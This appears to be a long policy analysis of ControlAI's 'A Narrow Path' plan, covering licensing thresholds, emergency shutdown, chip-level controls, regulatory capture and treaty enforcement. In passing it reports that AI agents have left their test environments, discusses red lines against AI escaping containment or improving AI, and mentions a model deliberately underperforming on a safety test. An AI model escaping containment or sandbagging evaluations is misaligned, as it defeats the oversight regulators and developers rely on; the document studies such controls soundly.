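Miotti and colleagues wrote Phase 0 for governments that would act immediately. A government adopting it in October 2026 would face companies that have probably crossed the red line on AIs improving AIs and have certainly had agents leave their test environments. It could withdraw the models involved, freeze development at the current level, or apply the rules only to new systems.

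Neither the plan's summary nor ControlAI's brief specifies which of these would apply. The brief's wording fits withdrawal better, since the prohibitions cover AI systems in general and make no exception for old ones. A company that already had a forbidden model would be in breach on the day the law took effect, and the regulator could delete the model. But the brief also proposes automatic approval for applications that don't significantly upgrade a licensed model, so ControlAI presumably expects many existing products to continue.

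The right choice may depend on the red line. Companies could stop using AI to improve AI fairly quickly, though their work would be much slower. Anthropic wrote nearly all its code without Claude less than two years ago, so it could presumably do so again. Withdrawing every model that AI had helped to build would be far more drastic, and might affect most of the leading companies' recent products. For models that can break out, the regulator could require better containment by a fixed date and withdraw any that still failed. It could treat models without safety cases the same way. A model above the limit on general intelligence would have to be withdrawn, because neither paperwork nor containment would bring it back under the limit.

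Other proposals rely more on a freeze. Sanders and Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. If a law were adopted late, the pause would cover the months or years before there were staff to enforce it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the draft treaty described earlier for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt dangerous advances and let people keep using current, safe AI applications. Wood preferred to start with specific prohibitions like ControlAI's, but wanted the agreement to acknowledge from the beginning that governments might have to switch to a pause on all new AI if the science of intelligence went badly. That switch is a fallback rather than a penalty, because it replaces the red lines with a broader rule.

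A freeze looks like the most practical starting point, since it doesn't require regulators to judge every existing model at once. But it would protect people less in 2026 than it would have in 2024. The models companies kept would already be able to do much of the research needed to improve on them, so someone with a copy and enough chips could continue that research in secret. A freeze would therefore have to restrict what companies used their existing models for, and regulators would again face the problem of inspecting companies' internal work.

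Models that anyone can already download are the hardest case. Miotti argued in the interview that once terrorists or hostile states have dangerous systems, governments have to find a way to remove their access. The more such systems spread, he said, the more surveillance a stable world would need. He called this worse than preventing the spread now, though perhaps still worth it compared with dying. If downloadable models crossed a red line before governments acted, such surveillance might be the only fallback left, and it would intrude on far more people than the rules on AI companies it replaced.

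## National licensing: thresholds, emergency shutdown and failure of the regulator

Regulators can enforce the red lines only against developers they know about, and ControlAI wants to find those developers through licensing. Companies above certain sizes would need permission before they trained a model, ran a large data centre or built a product on a powerful model. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, said licensing differs from ordinary regulation mainly in its timing, because developers register with a government body and follow set practices during training, before a model reaches the market. In 2023 US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI models.

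ControlAI has written three versions of its brief on the regulator: a general one for any country, one for Britain and one for the United States. The thresholds are the same in all three, but the regulator's powers differ, and none of the briefs goes as far as the 2024 plan.

### Who needs a licence

Suppose a start-up rents chips from a cloud company and trains a model using 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A software firm then uses the model in an app that writes up doctors' notes. The start-up would need a training licence, because it used more than 10^25 FLOP. The cloud company would need a compute licence if its data centre could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. The software firm would need an application licence, because it built a product on a licensed model.

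To get a training licence, a developer must present a detailed plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous. In the general and British briefs, the plan has to match the promises AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. The American brief refers to existing industrial safety boards instead. The licensing threshold is fairly low by current standards. The European Union uses the same figure, and *Compute Thresholds*, an unsigned wiki article, describes it as capturing models of roughly GPT-4's scale. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the leading companies would presumably need a licence for nearly every major model they train now.

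The compute licence would affect more organisations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so around a hundred of them would reach the threshold. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and, much as banks do, check who their customers are. ControlAI wants to stop anyone from using large amounts of computing power for unregulated AI development. The low threshold helps with this, but it would probably also cover many universities and ordinary companies that never train a dangerous model.

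The regulator would approve most application licences automatically, because most products wouldn't significantly increase a model's capabilities. The American brief also requires applicants to declare what the model is for and in which sectors people will use it. This should stop a company from building a dangerous general model and seeking approval for only one narrow use. The word "significant" is the weak point, because developers can make a model much more capable without further training by connecting it to other software, and they would be the first to judge whether the increase was significant.

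The Apart Research contest entry on the plan, summarised on Longterm Wiki, also called the licensing framework inequitable. The summary gives no reason, but a plausible one is that large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. The entry proposed starting oversight earlier, when manufacturers make the chips. That could spare some small developers, since regulators would watch a few factories more closely and thousands of chip owners less.

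### What the regulator may do

In the 2024 plan, national regulators could stop a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently, have teams fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. ControlAI's general brief kept only licence removal, deletion and prosecution, and the British and American briefs list no penalties. All three briefs keep a safety board that can order the shutdown of models and applications.

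ControlAI probably cut the list of penalties to make the proposal easier for legislators to accept. This is reasonable in a two-page brief, and a bill could restore them later. But a legislator working only from ControlAI's British brief would learn that the regulator can switch off a model and would find no stated consequence for the company that built it.

None of the briefs mentions fines. Regulators in other industries use small penalties for small breaches and close businesses only in the worst cases. A regulator whose only tools were revocation, deletion and prosecution might overlook a late report or a sloppy customer check because every available punishment would be too severe. Developers would then learn that minor breaches go unpunished.

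The American brief is also weaker on the red lines. The general version says AI systems "must not be able to" escape their environment, while the American version says only that they must not escape. Under the American wording, a regulator might have to wait until a system escaped before it could act. The American brief would also forbid AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which must be a drafting mistake, because read literally it permits only systems for which no robust safety case can be made. Any lawyer would correct this, but it shows that the briefs are sketches and that much depends on the final text of a law.

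### Emergency shutdown

When a licensed project goes wrong, the main measure in ControlAI's licensing regime is an emergency shutdown. It is for cases in which the regulator can't wait for a licence hearing, such as a model attacking other companies' computers or a training run producing something much more capable than its developer expected.

Developers need shutdown procedures to get a training licence, and the 2024 plan also calls on cloud providers to build shutdown mechanisms. It makes sense to involve both, because the developer knows which model is misbehaving and where its copies are running, while the provider controls the machines and can cut off a developer that refuses to act or has lost control of its system. A shutdown would probably begin with an order from the regulator. The developer would stop the model, and the provider would disconnect the machines if the developer was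 too slow. Someone would then have to make sure that nobody restarted the model from a stored copy.

A regulator can reverse a shutdown if the alarm turns out to be false, and investigators may need the stopped model to find out what happened. Deleting the model prevents a restart, but only if the regulator finds every copy. So it seems better to shut a system down first and decide later whether to delete it.

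A commenter on the plan's summary objected that developers and computing providers might be slow to use the kill switch because doing so would be costly and painful for them. The commenter asked why the regulator shouldn't hold the switch, with companies free to sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The commenter then thought that Miotti and colleagues did intend something like this in the long run, through controls built into chips, and that shutdown by the companies was a stopgap.

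The objection is a good one. A company that stops its main model loses revenue immediately, and its customers may include hospitals and banks that can't easily do without it. It would also be deciding on incomplete evidence, when waiting another day could show that nothing was wrong. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that companies sometimes accept these consequences. But the first came after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems, and OpenAI chose the length and scope itself. It would be unwise to expect the same from a company whose problem was still secret.

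Giving the regulator the power to order a shutdown solves only part of this problem. If companies could sue over every mistaken shutdown, a regulator with a small budget might hesitate as much as the companies do. Agreeing on triggers beforehand would help, so that certain events, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, led to a shutdown without anyone having to weigh the cost at the time. The law could then provide compensation from public funds for honest mistakes.

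Shutdowns can also fail for practical reasons. The engineer with the right password may be on holiday, or a copy of the model may be running with a second provider that nobody contacts. Regular drills would uncover such problems cheaply. Before granting a licence, a regulator could require the developer to shut the model down within a fixed time, and it could repeat the test every year. Hospitals and other customers would also find out whether their backup arrangements worked.

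Other proposals treat shutdown as more than a company's duty. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier set of proposals on extinction risk from AI, would have an international institution maintain a "kill switch" to halt AI development or withdraw a model in an emergency. *Summary* (2026), an overview of AI governance by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends building an off switch that governments could use to halt dangerous development, and notes that the necessary monitoring would also help against misuse. This is a useful argument for building the system early, because a government that doubts the extinction risk may still want to know who is using large numbers of chips.

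### Controls built into chips

If a chip can block its own use, a regulator doesn't have to rely on a company's willingness to act. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that researchers including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were working on prototypes. Such a chip could check whether a training run was authorised, whether the developer's licence was still valid and how much computing power the run was using. He said this could provide better visibility than inspectors have over nuclear programmes.

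*The AI regulator's toolbox*, an overview of policy options, describes these mechanisms as tamper-resistant features that would be harder to bypass than software. One example is an odometer, which records how much computing a chip has done. Designers could also make chips require a new permission after each set amount of computing. A regulator could then stop a model by withholding the next permission, and a smuggled chip would stop working when its last permission ran out.

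A few companies dominate the production of advanced chips, chiefly ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and Nvidia in the United States, so governments would need to persuade or compel only those firms to add the controls. But the controls would go into new chips, and older ones would keep running without them for years. Proposals also generally limit the controls to the most advanced chips. Until most of the world's computing power had them, regulators would have to rely on inspections and on companies obeying orders.

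They would also need to know where the chips were. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats location tracking as essential, because authorities can't inspect or shut down hardware they can't find. It also argues that once someone has trained a dangerous system, rules about training become less relevant and governments need to control inference, the computation used to run a model. This matters more now than when ControlAI wrote its plan. The training licence doesn't control inference, but the compute licence can, since it covers a data centre whatever its chips are doing, and so can the shutdown power. If governments adopted the scheme today, those two parts would probably do more than the training licence to control the models that already exist.

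### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its value

A limit of 10^25 FLOP restricts developers less each year if they learn to do more with the same computation. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at the limit can achieve what would have taken *g*^*t* times as much computation at the start. After five years, that is 3^5 = 243 times as much if efficiency triples each year, and 6^5 = 7,776 times as much if it improves sixfold each year.

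These rates are illustrative but not arbitrary. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of progress in training methods amounts to a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the fast end of their range to about 5.3. A rate of three is close to their central estimate, while six is a little more pessimistic than their range.

The table shows the effect on a data centre running at 10^17 operations per second, the most allowed without a compute licence. The last two columns give the time it would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

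| Years since the limit was set | Gain at 3 times a year | Gain at 6 times a year | Training time at 3 times a year | Training time at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 13 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 27 | 216 | 43 days | 5 days |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 | 5 days | 4 hours |

After five years at the slower rate, a data centre too small to need a compute licence could train the equivalent of today's GPT-4-scale model in less than a week. Training would take far less than 10^25 FLOP, so the developer wouldn't need a training licence either, and the regulator wouldn't learn of the model through licensing.

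This is tolerable if a GPT-4-scale model isn't dangerous. The bigger worry is a developer who keeps using the full 10^25 FLOP and gets a model equivalent to one trained with more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP today. The threshold then no longer separates ordinary models from dangerous ones. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", meaning that the measurable stand-in a rule relies on stops tracking what its authors cared about.

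In all three briefs, a safety board sets the licensing thresholds with advice from a scientific group, so it could presumably lower them without waiting for a new law. This is an important safeguard, because legislatures would be far too slow. But the compute threshold would have to fall a long way to keep covering a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. After five years at the slower rate, it would need to be about 4 × 10^22, which is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At the faster rate, it would need to be about 1.3 × 10^21, an amount of computation that a single H100 chip running at full speed could perform in about two weeks.

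No regulator could license everyone who owns one good chip, at least not without surveillance that most people would reject. Long before the threshold fell that far, each reduction would bring in more companies doing harmless work, and they would lobby against the next one. The board would find it easier to leave the threshold alone. The threshold could instead fall automatically each year unless the board voted to stop it, so that inaction would make the rule stricter. But such a formula would capture many harmless models. As Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, laws have to identify which models pose the greatest dangers, and a formula based on computation alone would gradually stop doing that.

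The commenter mentioned earlier pointed to the same weakness when doubting that monitoring data centres would stop better algorithms. Miotti's main reply is the test against human remote workers, which he presented as a fail-safe for a breakthrough in efficiency. He acknowledged that models such as o1, which use more computation after training, challenge limits on training, but denied that they invalidate the approach, because the red lines don't depend on computation.

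A developer normally applies for a licence before training, and the regulator can refuse. Under the fail-safe, though, nobody would know that a model needed a licence until it had been trained and had passed the test. The regulator would then have to either approve a system it might have refused beforehand or order its deletion. This is still better than relying on the threshold alone, because the regulator would at least find out about the model, but it would be too late to prevent its training.

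Regulators could also license companies instead of models. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes rules that apply once a developer spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. Spending should remain a useful measure for longer than FLOP, because a company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI is worth watching however efficient its methods are. Regulators could also see the company's algorithmic research as well as its large training runs. The approach would miss a small group that made a breakthrough with little money, so it would work best alongside FLOP thresholds. MIRI goes further and would steer key researchers towards safer activities. That would address better algorithms more directly than any licence, but governments would have to take an interest in what individual scientists work on.

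### A test of the plan against Chinese politics

Licensing needs a regulator that will refuse licenses to powerful companies. Another entrant in Apart Research's 2025 event asked whether China could have one, and concluded that Phase 0 relies on unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works.

The 2024 plan asks for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". The entrant argues that in China such a regulator would come under pressure from the central government, local governments and the companies themselves. It might follow the rules at first, then under-report a training run or accept a test on which a model had deliberately performed badly. Such concessions would accumulate until a laboratory was approaching superintelligence and the regulator was either unaware or complicit. The entrant cites failed attempts to regulate the power industry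 independently in the early 2000s, and a 2025 report on AI safety in China that described enforcement by the two leading agencies as "selective and uneven".

Local officials are a separate problem because they do much of the daily enforcement, but their careers benefit from growth and investment, so they have reasons to protect a successful AI company in their region. The entrant had seen this during China's campaign against air pollution, which began in 2013. Authorities in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials might similarly protect a leading local AI company by delaying inspections or filtering the information that reaches the regulator.

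Companies could also evade the compute thresholds. In the entrant's example, a laboratory trains several pieces of a model on local and smuggled chips, each below the threshold, and merges them after a basic audit. Splitting a model across machines is normal practice and doesn't reduce the total computation, so a sensible law would add up the computation used for all the pieces. But inspectors would have to know that the pieces belonged to the same model, and they would be relying on the company's own paperwork. The 2024 plan draws on Western industries in which companies monitor themselves through review boards and compliance training. The entrant expects self-monitoring to be weaker in China and cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data.

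The entrant lists Ant Group, a financial technology company, as one of the cases suggesting that nominally independent Chinese agencies lack real independence. Regulators stopped its stock market launch in 2020, days before it was due. That may show political influence, but it also shows that Beijing can stop one of the country's most valuable companies almost overnight. The entrant makes a similar point at the end, that strong national mandates could embed safety commitments in Chinese laboratories if the leadership wanted them.

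The entrant proposes that the plan stop insisting on independent regulators and instead ask for competence, transparency and outside checks. The model is China's civilian nuclear industry, whose regulators work within Party-led ministries but alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. For local governments, the entrant suggests sending foreign equipment and training, which would also let observers in, and giving the central government more control. Developers would log snapshots of their models during training, and security features in chips would make evasion harder. The Communist Party committees that already exist inside technology companies could enforce the rules, if their members cared about AI safety.

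The nuclear comparison is the most convincing of these because it describes an arrangement that, by most accounts, already works. Relying on Party committees is much less convincing. If the national leadership decided it wanted superintelligence, the committees would presumably help build it. The entrant also admits that more centralised control is hard to reconcile with independent regulation and has its own risks. No national regulator can solve the problem of a government changing its mind in this way, so it falls to the treaty.

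The same questions about pressure and local loyalty apply outside China, for example to an American state with a large data centre, although independent courts and a free press there make it harder to hide what regulators are doing. The entrant thinks the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle to governing AI than China is.

### If the regulator is captured, overruled or never created

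ControlAI's American brief includes some protection against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A panel of commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would lead the agency. Their terms would be staggered, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. This balances the parties, but a company that persuaded both would face little resistance.

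The proposed funding may even make regulatory capture more likely. ControlAI suggests that fees from the companies it regulates could fund the agency, as drug makers' fees partly fund the US Food and Drug Administration, to "align incentives" and ensure prompt decisions. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, compared with the hundreds that make medicines, so one company's fees could be a substantial part of the budget, and refusing its licence would put the regulator's staff at risk of losing their jobs. A levy that companies had to pay whether or not they received a licence would reduce this problem, as would ordinary public funding.

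A government might also overrule a regulator that was doing its job. In Britain, ControlAI would place the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. The American regulator would be outside the Commerce Department, and its commissioners' fixed terms would partly protect it from the President. How much protection those terms provide depends on the courts. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has a similar design, well before their terms ended. A president who wanted a particular model released could try to dismiss an AI regulator's commissioners in the same way.

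All three briefs give the regulator nearly every power in the scheme, including granting licences, setting thresholds, judging safety cases and ordering shutdowns. If it failed, all of these functions would fail at about the same time, and none of the briefs names another body to take over. A legislature could reduce the danger fairly easily by letting public prosecutors enforce the red lines without the regulator's consent, giving courts the power to order a shutdown at the request of an injured company, and protecting employees who report breaches. Liability for harm, which Miotti favours, would also still apply if the regulator failed, but only works if a liable party still exists.

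The regulator might never be created. According to the British brief, the government had promised to turn its AI Security Institute into a statutory body. But the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. In the United States, LawAI expects that licensing chips and frontier AI development would probably need substantial new legislation, which could be months or years away. Until then, the government would have to rely on its existing powers.

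The American brief contains a kind of fallback in a footnote, where ControlAI says Congress could leave the institute in the Commerce Department, move it to another department such as Energy or Homeland Security, or create a coordinating body instead. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because rules protecting Americans from surveillance would make it hard for those agencies to work with American companies. These options would help if Congress objected to a new agency, but not if it didn't want licensing.

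### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to ControlAI's proposal and uses the same threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must assess those risks, try to break the model's safeguards and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. But developers don't need permission before training, so the Commission would normally act after the model exists.

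The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has already had a test. OpenAI told the Commission's AI Office about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, but the Act may not require a report of every such incident. LawAI explains that a developer's duty to report depends entirely on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers only AI systems, meaning particular set-ups that someone can deploy. The Act treats a model as a component of a system, so an incident involving a model inside a laboratory, before it becomes part of any product, could arguably fall outside the definition. ControlAI's scheme avoids this particular gap because its red lines cover development as well as deployment.

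American states have gone less far. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 FLOP, ten times ControlAI's threshold. Large developers must publish their safety policies, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation. An Illinois law in force since the same month covers employers' use of AI in decisions such as hiring, not the training of models. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers must register from November. Registration would tell the state who the developers are, but the state doesn't approve their training runs.

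None of these laws requires a licence to train a model. LawAI also mentions recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to events like the Hugging Face attack.

The federal government has meanwhile built something closer to licensing without a statute. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells the national security agencies to design a benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. Developers may then volunteer an unreleased model, give the government up to thirty days of early access and help choose the trusted partners who can use it first. The newsletter article *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that within a few weeks the government had used this arrangement to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

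This suggests that a government can influence AI companies quickly when it wants to, even without a new agency. The arrangement has two large gaps compared with ControlAI's plan. It begins after training, when a dangerous model would already exist, and a developer can decline to take part. A later president could also cancel it without the agreement of a court or legislature.

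## International treaty and institutions: states that refuse, cheat or leave

A laboratory in one country could build superintelligence even if every other country enforced its licensing rules perfectly. *A Narrow Path* addresses this danger in two phases. In Phase 0, states would sign a treaty on common red lines, and each member would enforce it through its own regulator. In Phase 1, they would set up permanent international institutions to keep the restrictions from breaking down.

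A treaty can take effect as soon as enough governments ratify it, but an international agency also needs a headquarters, a budget and trained staff, which usually take years to arrange. Until then, a member that suspected another of cheating could complain only to other governments. The contest entrant who studied how the plan would fare in China noticed that it leaves this gap, because it addresses defection by states in Phase 1, after the treaty system exists.

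Phase 1 of the plan would set up an International AI Safety Commission to oversee the rules, an International AI Tribunal to hear disputes, and the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a laboratory where member states would work together on AI safety.

How such a system would treat a hostile government depends on its detailed rules. The year before the plan appeared, Miotti drafted a complete treaty whose articles are specific enough to check against that case.

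### The treaty Miotti drafted in 2023

Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed fourteen treaty articles built around limits on training computation in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, credits the draft to both Miotti and Akash Wasil. The draft borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*.

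Under the draft, members would ban any AI system, civilian or military, trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems trained with 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules such as outside audits. GPT-3, released in 2020, would have been in this range. GPT-4 was probably well over the upper limit, and since the ban covers possession and use as well as development, OpenAI would have had to withdraw it. Members would also prohibit human-level AI however little computation it took.

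ControlAI's later proposals keep much of this structure but loosen the limits.

| Feature | 2023 draft treaty | ControlAI's later proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | Licence needed above 10^25 FLOP |
| Limit on general ability | No human-level AI | No AI that surpasses humans at general tasks |
| Who changes the thresholds | Yearly conference of members, and later an international agency | Safety board in each national regulator |
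| Emergencies | Each state prepares and tests a plan to halt development | National regulator can order a shutdown |
| International research | One agency, which would also check compliance | GUARD, alongside a commission and a tribunal |

In 2023 Miotti wanted to forbid models trained with a tenth of the computing power at which ControlAI would now require a licence. One likely reason for the change is that companies had already passed the old limit, and it is much harder for a government to ban products that millions of people use than products that don't exist yet. The red lines on capabilities make up for some of the difference, if regulators can enforce them.

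Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, because better training methods would weaken them. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, training would become almost three times as efficient between yearly reviews, but only about a fifth more efficient between reviews two months apart.

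The draft also doesn't make clear who would lower the limit. One article has the members review it at their conference, while another makes an international agency responsible for adjusting it. That agency would exist only after further negotiations. The draft has no voting rule, so a few members could presumably block a reduction. ControlAI's national boards could act faster, but they could also set different thresholds, and companies could then move to the country with the loosest one.

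The article on emergencies has aged better. Every member would have to show that it could stop a training run before or immediately after it crossed the limit, or cut off access to a dangerous model, and would have to repeat the test at regular intervals. National leaders would have a hotline for AI emergencies, and members would protect whistleblowers. These measures would cost little, and most would be useful even to governments that doubted the risk of extinction. They work best when a company is out of control and its government wants to stop it, but they don't help if the government is running the project.

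The articles on enforcement leave the most to be negotiated later. Members would have to report where their large concentrations of advanced chips were, in a way that allowed for inspection and the discovery of secret sites. But independent investigators could enter a country only under a protocol that members still had to negotiate "in good faith", and the agency would depend on a similar promise. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and they still have thousands of warheads.

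### If a major power never joins

The draft would take effect 60 days after the second country ratified it, so a holdout couldn't block everyone else. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and has never come into force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. But a treaty that two small states can start may also run for years without binding any country that could build superintelligence. Scholefield and colleagues think a treaty would have to include both the United States and China to be effective.

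A country that stayed out would face no penalty under the draft. It might even share in the benefits of safe AI, which members promise to work towards distributing "globally". That promise therefore gives countries little incentive to sign.

Miotti expects states to join mainly because no government would gain by building superintelligence first, which is the reasoning behind the whole plan. This argument is strong for a government that agrees with him about the danger, but weaker for one that thinks the risk is modest and expects to build superintelligence first.

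A simple model illustrates the difference. Suppose a government values winning at *V*, losing to a rival at −*V*, and a catastrophe at −*L*. It thinks a race would end in catastrophe with probability *p*. An agreement that stops everyone is worth zero. If two governments are equally likely to win, the gain and the loss cancel out, the race is worth −*pL*, and both should prefer the agreement however small *p* is. A government with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 0.6(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. If *L* is nine times *V*, it should refuse the agreement whenever *p* is below about 6%.

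The figures are invented, but they show why the leading country may be the hardest to recruit, and why a change in its leaders' beliefs about risk could matter more than any reward the other members could offer. In this model, a country also becomes more willing to sign as its rivals catch up, but by the time they have caught up, every country is closer to superintelligence.

Critics have focused on this weakness. The Apart Research contest entry preserved by Longterm Wiki concluded that states need more incentives to sign the Phase 0 treaty, and its reviewer agreed. The order of the phases may contribute to the problem, because members would have to accept expensive restrictions straight away, while GUARD and a stable system of shared benefits would come later, if at all.

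Scholefield and colleagues discuss joint research, benefit sharing and access to trade as incentives, and consider the last two the most promising. They describe a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation would certify countries that met AI standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The risk of losing customers might sway a government that didn't care about the treaty itself. Scholefield and colleagues also cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms.

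Trade pressure would work well against most countries, because they import their AI chips. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on this dependence by denying countries outside the treaty access to AI chips and chip manufacturing. Trade pressure would work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and less well against China as its chip industry improves. If the United States refused to join, a chip embargo might not be possible, since much of the supply chain depends on American technology.

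Cost alone probably wouldn't stop a determined country that refused to join the treaty from building superintelligence. A Narrow Path suggests in its introduction that this might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. A commenter on the online summary thought the estimate could be true but objected that Miotti and colleagues gave no source for it. Dozens of governments have annual budgets above $100 billion. If the estimate is right, the scarce resources are chips and skilled people, and a treaty would have to control at least one of them in countries that never signed it.

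Another way to reduce refusals is to ask for less at first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, includes a staged route to the full agreement, and the institute doesn't expect governments to adopt the final version soon. A hesitant government could begin with undemanding steps, such as reporting its chips, and find out whether its rivals were doing the same. But AI development would continue during the early stages, so this approach makes sense only if those stages are short or already slow the most dangerous work. ControlAI later considered a separate strategy, which is what other countries could do without the major powers.

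### If a member cheats

A government that expects to lose a race, or to win it only half the time, has good reason to want a ban. But once everyone else has stopped, a secret project has no competitors. In the model above, a government gains by cheating if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pL*, which with the same figures means any *p* below 10%. An evenly matched government that put the risk at 5% would therefore want both to have the ban and to break it, and would assume that its rivals were thinking the same way.

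Arms control agreements usually deal with this temptation to cheat through retaliation. If one side builds forbidden missiles, the other can build them too, and knowing this discourages both from cheating. Retaliation in kind makes little sense for superintelligence because, if Miotti is right about the danger, a country that responded to a secret project by starting its own would create a second project that could kill everyone. Members would need other punishments, and they would have to discover the cheating early enough for those punishments to work.

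Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of verification from least to most feasible: controls inside chips, on-site inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial intelligence. The last two don't require the suspect's cooperation and work best for large projects. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would use more than 100 megawatts, and satellites can find it by its cooling equipment and power lines. A site with a few hundred chips could look like any other office building. Members would find it harder to catch a government that spread out its chips, though doing so would also slow the training.

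Inspections would resolve many suspicions if governments were willing to ask for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years, despite several public accusations. Governments may have feared being wrong, or prompting a demand to inspect their own sites. An AI agency should therefore have routine access to the largest data centres, so that inspectors can visit without anyone making an accusation first.

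What would happen after a discovery is less clear. Under Miotti's draft, members would report suspected dangerous projects to the United Nations Security Council, and would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The draft doesn't list sanctions or mention force, but the UN Charter would still allow the Council to order sanctions or authorise military action if it found a threat to peace.

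The Council's five permanent members are the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, and each can veto such measures. The United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could therefore block any punishment for doing it. The system would work against a middle-sized country that all five wanted to punish, which is useful but probably not what the treaty most needs. Members could avoid the veto by agreeing in advance that certain findings, such as an inspector's report of an undeclared training run, would automatically stop chip exports to the country involved, though they would have to accept that the rule might one day apply to them.

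A court would help resolve a genuine dispute about what the treaty meant, but it would be much weaker against a powerful government that had decided to cheat. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. Neither country lost much as a result. The Phase 1 tribunal would face the same difficulty unless the other members had committed to enforcing its rulings.

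Whistleblowers might be the most valuable source of evidence against a secret state project, since one engineer can reveal what satellites miss. The draft would let them report either to their own state or to a trusted international body. If the state itself were cheating, only the international body would be useful, and the engineer would probably need asylum as well as legal protection. Scholefield and colleagues also note that inspections by an international institution could reduce suspicion between governments. This may be as important as catching cheats, since suspicion alone could drive members out of the treaty.

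### If a member withdraws

Miotti's draft lets a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain those events in a notice to the UN Secretary-General, and its withdrawal takes effect six months later. The wording closely follows the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea has invoked. That clause requires three months' notice to all the other members and the Security Council.

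North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. They asked to see two suspicious sites, and in March 1993 North Korea refused and announced its withdrawal. It suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect, and agreed in a 1994 deal with the United States to freeze its reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because only one day of the original notice remained.

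The International Atomic Energy Agency referred the matter to the Security Council the following month, but the Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, days after North Korea tested its first bomb. Governments mostly negotiated during the three years and nine months in between.

Miotti's longer notice period would have made little difference to this, because nothing in his clause prevents a state from giving notice, suspending it near the end and claiming the remaining days years later. The state alone decides whether the extraordinary events are serious enough to justify leaving, as North Korea did when it blamed American hostility. A member can also leave while under investigation, as North Korea first tried to do, so a cheating government that is about to lose a dispute with inspectors can withdraw to end their right to be there.

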